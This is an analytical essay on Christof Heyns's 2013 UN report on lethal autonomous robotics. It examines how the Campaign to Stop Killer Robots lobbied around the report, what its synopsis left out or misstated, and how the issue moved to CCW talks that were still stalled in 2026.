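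The change is explicit in a February 2016 report on the policing of demonstrations, which Heyns wrote with Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly. They recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. That recommendation alone is limited evidence of his view on war, because human rights law restricts the police more tightly than IHL restricts soldiers. But Heyns extended the argument to armed conflict in a 2017 article, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, published after he had left the UN post. He argued that a machine that kills without meaningful human control reduces its target to data and leaves that person nobody to appeal to. He had left this moral question open in 2013, and dignity was now his main reason for answering it.

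Heyns's position differed from the campaign's original demand. The prohibition depended on whether people kept meaningful control over a weapon's use, so a highly autonomous weapon could remain lawful if they did. That fits his earlier doubts about regulating hardware.

The campaign, which had called for a single ban, moved towards a similar position. In November 2019 it published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which instead proposed a treaty with three parts: a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, prohibitions on weapons that cannot be used with such control or that raise basic moral problems, and rules for using all other weapons that select targets through sensors. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic set out the same structure in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* in October 2020. They said the treaty needed a broad scope so that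 problematic systems would not escape it.

A government could have escaped a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons alone by adding a nominal supervisor and denying that its weapon was fully autonomous. With rules for the remaining systems, negotiators no longer had to classify every weapon as simply banned or allowed. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of IHL, also recommended a combination of prohibitions and restrictions. The campaign still wanted a permanent prohibition at the centre of the treaty, so it had not accepted a moratorium. In November 2026 the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, published *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* on its website, where it described its policy as new international law to ensure human control over force. The site still invited visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots".

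### The treaty demand in 2026

States had still not begun negotiating that treaty by late November 2026. They had been discussing the weapons under the CCW, whose review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

A majority of the convention's members favoured a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, said that 50 states had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported 98 states in favour of the broader aim of a binding instrument. The convention's 128 parties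 decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to stop a proposal.

The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The deleted words described the kind of treaty the campaign had been seeking since 2019. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the Associated Press confirmed the main result, reporting that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots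 agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold blamed both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, though the last objections he reported were Russian. Bot Mutiny noted that the American government mostly preferred to leave controls to individual states, which is close to what Anderson and Waxman had recommended in 2013.

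The consensus rule also applies to the new instrument, so Russia or the United States can still keep it from becoming binding. The word "preemptive" now describes the demand less accurately than it did. Activists told the Associated Press, as ABC News reported, that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Since states have not agreed on a framework, any national moratorium adopted on Heyns's terms in 2013 would still be in force.

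## How the campaign used the UN report

Heyns's report was online for almost five weeks before he presented it to the Human Rights Council. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots spent that time asking governments to endorse the report, although Heyns had not recommended the ban the campaign wanted. Wareham described the lobbying step by step in July 2013.

### Lobbying before the debate

The campaigners started briefing diplomats a week before the report was public. More than 20 diplomats came to a Human Rights Watch briefing in Geneva on 19 April, and eleven other countries, including Britain, France and the United States, sent apologies. The report went online on 26 April, and the campaign posted a statement welcoming it within 24 hours.

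On 30 April the campaign sent its members a model letter to adapt and post to their foreign ministers. The letter asked each government to explain its policy on fully autonomous weapons, to welcome the report and to endorse its recommendations, including the national moratorium. Campaigners in 14 countries sent versions of it, and the German and British governments were among those that replied.

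Human Rights Watch (2013) wrote a version of its letter for Eileen Donahoe, the American ambassador to the Council, arguing that endorsing the report would require very little of the United States. It said Heyns was in effect asking other states to do what the United States was already committing to do. This argument relied on a generous reading of the Pentagon's directive, which let senior officials approve the weapons. In the same letter, Human Rights Watch also called for a ban, saying that global standards prohibiting the weapons were in the American interest.

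The campaign asked governments to speak in the debate, attend its side event, and get Heyns's recommendations into the Council's next resolution on extrajudicial killings. On 28 May, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Peter Asaro of ICRAC briefed about 20 journalists at the UN in Geneva and then about 60 people, many of them diplomats, at the side event.

In a press release that day, Human Rights Watch (2013) quoted Goose urging every country to act on a "UN call to stop any plans for killer robots". The phrase overstated the report in two ways. The call came from one independent expert, Heyns, whose recommendations the Council had not yet discussed, and his list of activities to halt did not include development.

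### What the synopsis left out

On 21 May the campaign issued a four-page synopsis with the same title as the UN document, *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Much of it is quotation, and much of the selection is fair. The campaigners included the advantages that armies see in LARs, such as faster reactions and fewer dead soldiers, and Heyns's remark that robots would not act out of revenge or fear. They also included his praise for the Pentagon's directive and correctly called his main recommendation a moratorium.

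The campaigners left out most of what Heyns had said in the weapons' favour on the laws of war, including his suggestions that LARs might sometimes comply with IHL and that states might be obliged to use them if they complied better than soldiers. He repeats in the first paragraph of his conclusions that compliance is "foreseeable" under certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. The campaigners wrote only that robots would "likely not possess" the qualities necessary for compliance. In the passage they were quoting, Heyns says more firmly that robots "definitely" lack those qualities, but only that the law "often" requires them.

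The campaigners also left out Heyns's possible remedies for cases where no one could be held responsible, and his position that the burden of proof falls on those who want to deploy LARs. That position would have helped the campaigners' case, but it also implies that someone might meet the burden.

The campaigners quoted Heyns's recommendation as far as the word "use", leaving out the next clause, which made the moratoria last only until states had agreed on a framework. This omission matters most, because a diplomat who read only the synopsis would not have learnt what would end the moratoria.

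One sentence in the campaign's account of the report is wrong rather than incomplete. In paragraph 29, Heyns wrote that *if* the international legal framework has to be reinforced, states must do it while they still can. The campaigners said Heyns had found that new international law was "urgently needed", and quoted the end of his sentence as part of that finding.

A campaigner could defend all this as ordinary advocacy, which isn't expected to present the opposing case. The campaign put its name on the synopsis, stated openly that the synopsis supported the report as well as summarising it, and linked to the full text, which is only 22 pages long. The claim about new law also has some basis. Heyns reported wide acceptance that states needed some control beyond the general standards of international law, and the campaigners quoted him on this in the sentence after the claim.

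On the other hand, the campaigners promised the report's "major findings", which surely include whether the weapons could ever be lawful. Nearly all the omissions make a ban look more like Heyns's own conclusion. The campaigners also gave the synopsis to journalists, who may not have had time to read the original. They didn't correct it, and a year later they attached the same text, with the same sentence about new law, to their synopsis of Heyns's next report, *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2014).

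The synopsis's omissions are typical of lobbying, but its sentence about new law misreports Heyns. The controls he had in mind could have been codes of conduct, which are not law. The sentence probably misled few of the governments that mattered. Sierra Leone's delegate read out the report's clause about the international framework in the Council, and the American delegate quoted its remark about popular culture exaggerating the technology. Neither passage is in the synopsis, so someone in each delegation had read the report itself.

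### The moratorium as a first step

Beatrice Fihn of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) spoke for the campaign in the Council on 30 May. This was the campaign's first statement in any intergovernmental forum. She called for a treaty banning the weapons and urged states to carry out Heyns's recommendations, including an immediate moratorium, as "a first step towards a comprehensive international ban".

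The two demands are partly compatible, because a government that has halted its programme has fewer contracts and careers to protect when somebody proposes a ban. But calling the moratoria a "first step" assumed that a ban would follow, whereas Heyns had left states to decide what came next.

The campaigners also backed Heyns's expert panel. In *UN report on lethal autonomous robotics* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots), a web page posted just before the debate, they promised to do everything he had asked of NGOs, including supporting the panel's work. This was risky, because the panel might have recommended regulation.

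The International Association of Democratic Lawyers took a harder line in the same debate. Its delegate, Nicol Savia, welcomed the report but complained that Heyns "did not draw the necessary conclusions" from his study. Savia said that national moratoria were not enough and that states had to ban the weapons' development, production and use outright.

Savia's position was clearer than the campaign's. A government could endorse Heyns's moratorium to put off the question of a ban, and the campaign's position made that easier. But most governments had no policy on these weapons in 2013, and the campaign was offering them something they could accept without deciding on a treaty, though hardly any did.

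### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns told the Council that LARs might in certain circumstances save lives, including on the opposing side, according to UN Geneva's summary (2013). Article 36, a member of the campaign, reported in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) that he had warned of "mechanical slaughter" and called for a "collective pause", but didn't mention his remark about saving lives.

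Wareham counted two dozen states that spoke about the weapons. Her list of speakers includes Pakistan twice, the European Union and the UN's own disarmament office. In *Consensus* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013), its news report on the debate, the campaign named 20 states, which matches the statements that Wareham transcribed. The main positions were:

| Speaker | Moratorium or ban | Where to take the subject |
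|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | A ban, since national moratoria did not go far enough | No preference stated |
| Sierra Leone | Moratoria | Heyns's panel |
| Cuba | Moratoria | No preference stated |
| Brazil | No position | Heyns's panel, and perhaps the CCW for any future rules |
| Switzerland | No position | Heyns's panel |
| France | No position, but no plans to acquire the weapons | The CCW |
| United States | No position | A forum focused on IHL |
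| European Union | No position | UN arms control forums |
| United Kingdom | Against a ban | Other forums than the Council |
| China | No position, further study needed | No preference stated |

Pakistan argued from its experience of drones that states can hardly restrict a technology once armies are using it. It cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, as did the UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, in a statement read out by a colleague. UN Geneva wrote that "several delegations" had recommended a ban, but in Wareham's transcript Pakistan is the only state that did so outright. The Organization of the Islamic Conference, for which Pakistan also spoke, only asked Heyns whether moratoria would be enough. Support for the moratorium was also limited. Cuba's written statement did not mention it, and Cuba's delegate added the support while speaking.

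Britain was the only state to openly reject a ban, arguing that existing law was sufficient. Article 36 and the campaign's news report both said that Britain opposed the moratorium too, but the British delegate had not mentioned it, and Wareham's July account refers only to the ban.

Article 36 used the debate to criticise the British government the same day, in a press release titled *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013). Britain was the only state to reject Heyns's proposed moratorium, but its allies had not endorsed it. The United States, France and the European Union agreed with Britain that the Human Rights Council was the wrong place for the subject. Germany said three of Heyns's four recommendations to states were worth considering, but left out the moratorium.

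### A moratorium in the text and a ban in the headline

Wareham's account ends with a long list of press coverage. Most of the listed headlines that mention Heyns's demand describe it accurately. The Associated Press and Reuters wrote "moratorium", AFP wrote "freeze" and the New York Times wrote "halt".

Some news outlets reported Heyns's call for a moratorium as a call for a ban. The Hill, a Washington newspaper, ran the headline "UN official calls for ban on 'killer robots'". The legal news service JURIST made the same error in the title of *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, although the article's first sentence correctly says that Heyns had urged the Council to impose a moratorium. The technology site DVICE wrote that the UN had hopped aboard the "Stop Killer Robots" bus, treating Heyns's position as that of both the campaign and the UN as a whole.

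The campaign didn't write these headlines, and its press material kept the word "moratorium". But it had presented the report to journalists alongside its demand for a ban, which made the report's recommendation easy to confuse with that demand. The confusion helped the campaign, because a UN official calling for a ban is a better endorsement than one calling for a pause.

### From the Council to the CCW

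Sweden, which traditionally drafts the Council's resolution on extrajudicial executions, said during the debate that its 2014 text would include paragraphs "on the substance of the issue". In context, "the issue" was executions in general, but Wareham took the phrase to mean Heyns's recommendations on robots. The resolution contained very little of what the campaigners wanted.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, which members adopted without a vote on 26 June 2014, "notes with appreciation" in one sentence Heyns's reports on lethal autonomous robotics, journalists and policing. The Council invited states to give the recommendations "due consideration", but it did not call for moratoria or ask for the panel.

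There is no sign that the High Commissioner for Human Rights ever convened the panel either. When Heyns listed the UN bodies that had taken up the subject by April 2014, he named the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the disarmament office, a UN research institute and the CCW, but no panel.

By October 2013 the subject had moved to a different forum, and France was gathering support for talks under the CCW. That month Human Rights Watch (2013) cited Heyns's call for moratoria and a panel as evidence that governments were paying attention. In the same press release, Goose called a preemptive ban "the only viable solution", a view Heyns did not share. Human Rights Watch also claimed that every country in the May debate had agreed on the need for urgent international action, but China had said that work on the issue was at a very preliminary stage, and Britain had seen no need for new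 law.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reports that on 11 November the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts. Three days later, Wareham told the convention's members that the campaign supported the proposal and wanted a ban (*Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*, Wareham, 2013). On 15 November the members agreed to hold the meeting in May 2014 and extended it to four days.

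The mandate was only to discuss questions about the technology. The campaign nonetheless called the decision historic in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013) and hoped for a new CCW protocol banning the weapons. It also kept urging states to adopt the national moratoria Heyns had asked for.

The campaigners had good reason to welcome the CCW as a forum, because it had produced the ban on blinding lasers. But the governments least keen on Heyns's proposals had also asked for this kind of forum. Discussion there would centre on IHL and armed conflict, while Heyns had also worried about police forces and about killings outside recognised wars. The convention's consensus rule was another drawback and was still holding up a treaty in 2026. In *An Agenda for Action* (2022), Human Rights Watch complained that nearly ten years of talks had produced no tangible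 results and urged states to negotiate elsewhere.

Heyns welcomed the move but didn't want the Council to drop the subject. His 2014 report is mainly about policing. It has three paragraphs on autonomous weapons and one recommendation about them, that the Council should "remain seized" of the issue and make its voice heard. He argued that states were less likely to find a lasting solution if only the disarmament bodies or only the human rights bodies dealt with the issue.

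Reaching Critical Will's *Killer robots in the 26th Human Rights Council* (2014) states that Heyns repeated the call for moratoria in those paragraphs. The campaign reprinted their full text, which contains no such call, though he may have made it in person.

In June 2014 only nine of the 32 speakers who responded to Heyns mentioned autonomous weapons, according to WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014). Brazil, Pakistan and the Islamic states' group wanted the Council to stay involved, while Australia, Britain and the United States wanted to leave the matter to disarmament forums. By then the campaign had reversed the order of its demands. It asked states to work for a ban or, "as an interim measure", to adopt Heyns's moratorium. Another special rapporteur, Morris Tidball-Binz, later brought a report on autonomous weapons to the Council's 56th session, as Stop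 Killer Robots noted.

### Who received the credit

Scholars have mostly attributed the rise of autonomous weapons as an issue to the work of NGOs. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) write that governments agree almost unanimously that the campaign brought autonomous weapons into the UN's arms control talks. World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* dates the issue's rise to 2012, when Human Rights Watch took it up after other advocacy groups had ignored it. The political science blog Duck of Minerva describes the CCW mandate as a "tremendous agenda-setting success" for the campaign.

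*'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) argues that disarmament campaigns begin when experienced NGO staff have spare time and money and want to be first on a new issue, and that political events matter less. If this is right, the prospect of a UN report had little to do with the campaign's launch. But the theory is about why NGOs start campaigns, so it doesn't explain why 20 governments discussed autonomous weapons five weeks after the launch.

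Rosert and Sauer also thought the campaign had chosen the wrong main argument. They thought it was less clear that these weapons would break IHL than it had been with landmines, and advised the campaigners to stress human dignity and demand human control rather than a ban. Heyns had raised the same doubt about IHL in 2013, in passages the campaigners left out of their synopsis.

Thompson Chengeta, Heyns's doctoral student at the University of Pretoria, credited the report with an "immediate and comprehensive" international response, citing a meeting in the House of Commons within a month and a resolution of the European Parliament. Chengeta was one of four assistants who helped write the report, so he was hardly neutral, and the fact that these events followed the report does not show that it caused them.

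The report's link to the Human Rights Council debate on 30 May 2013 is much clearer. States held the debate because a special rapporteur had presented a report, which no NGO could have done. The campaign later used the debate as a starting point, announcing in November 2013 that 44 countries had spoken publicly about the weapons since then.
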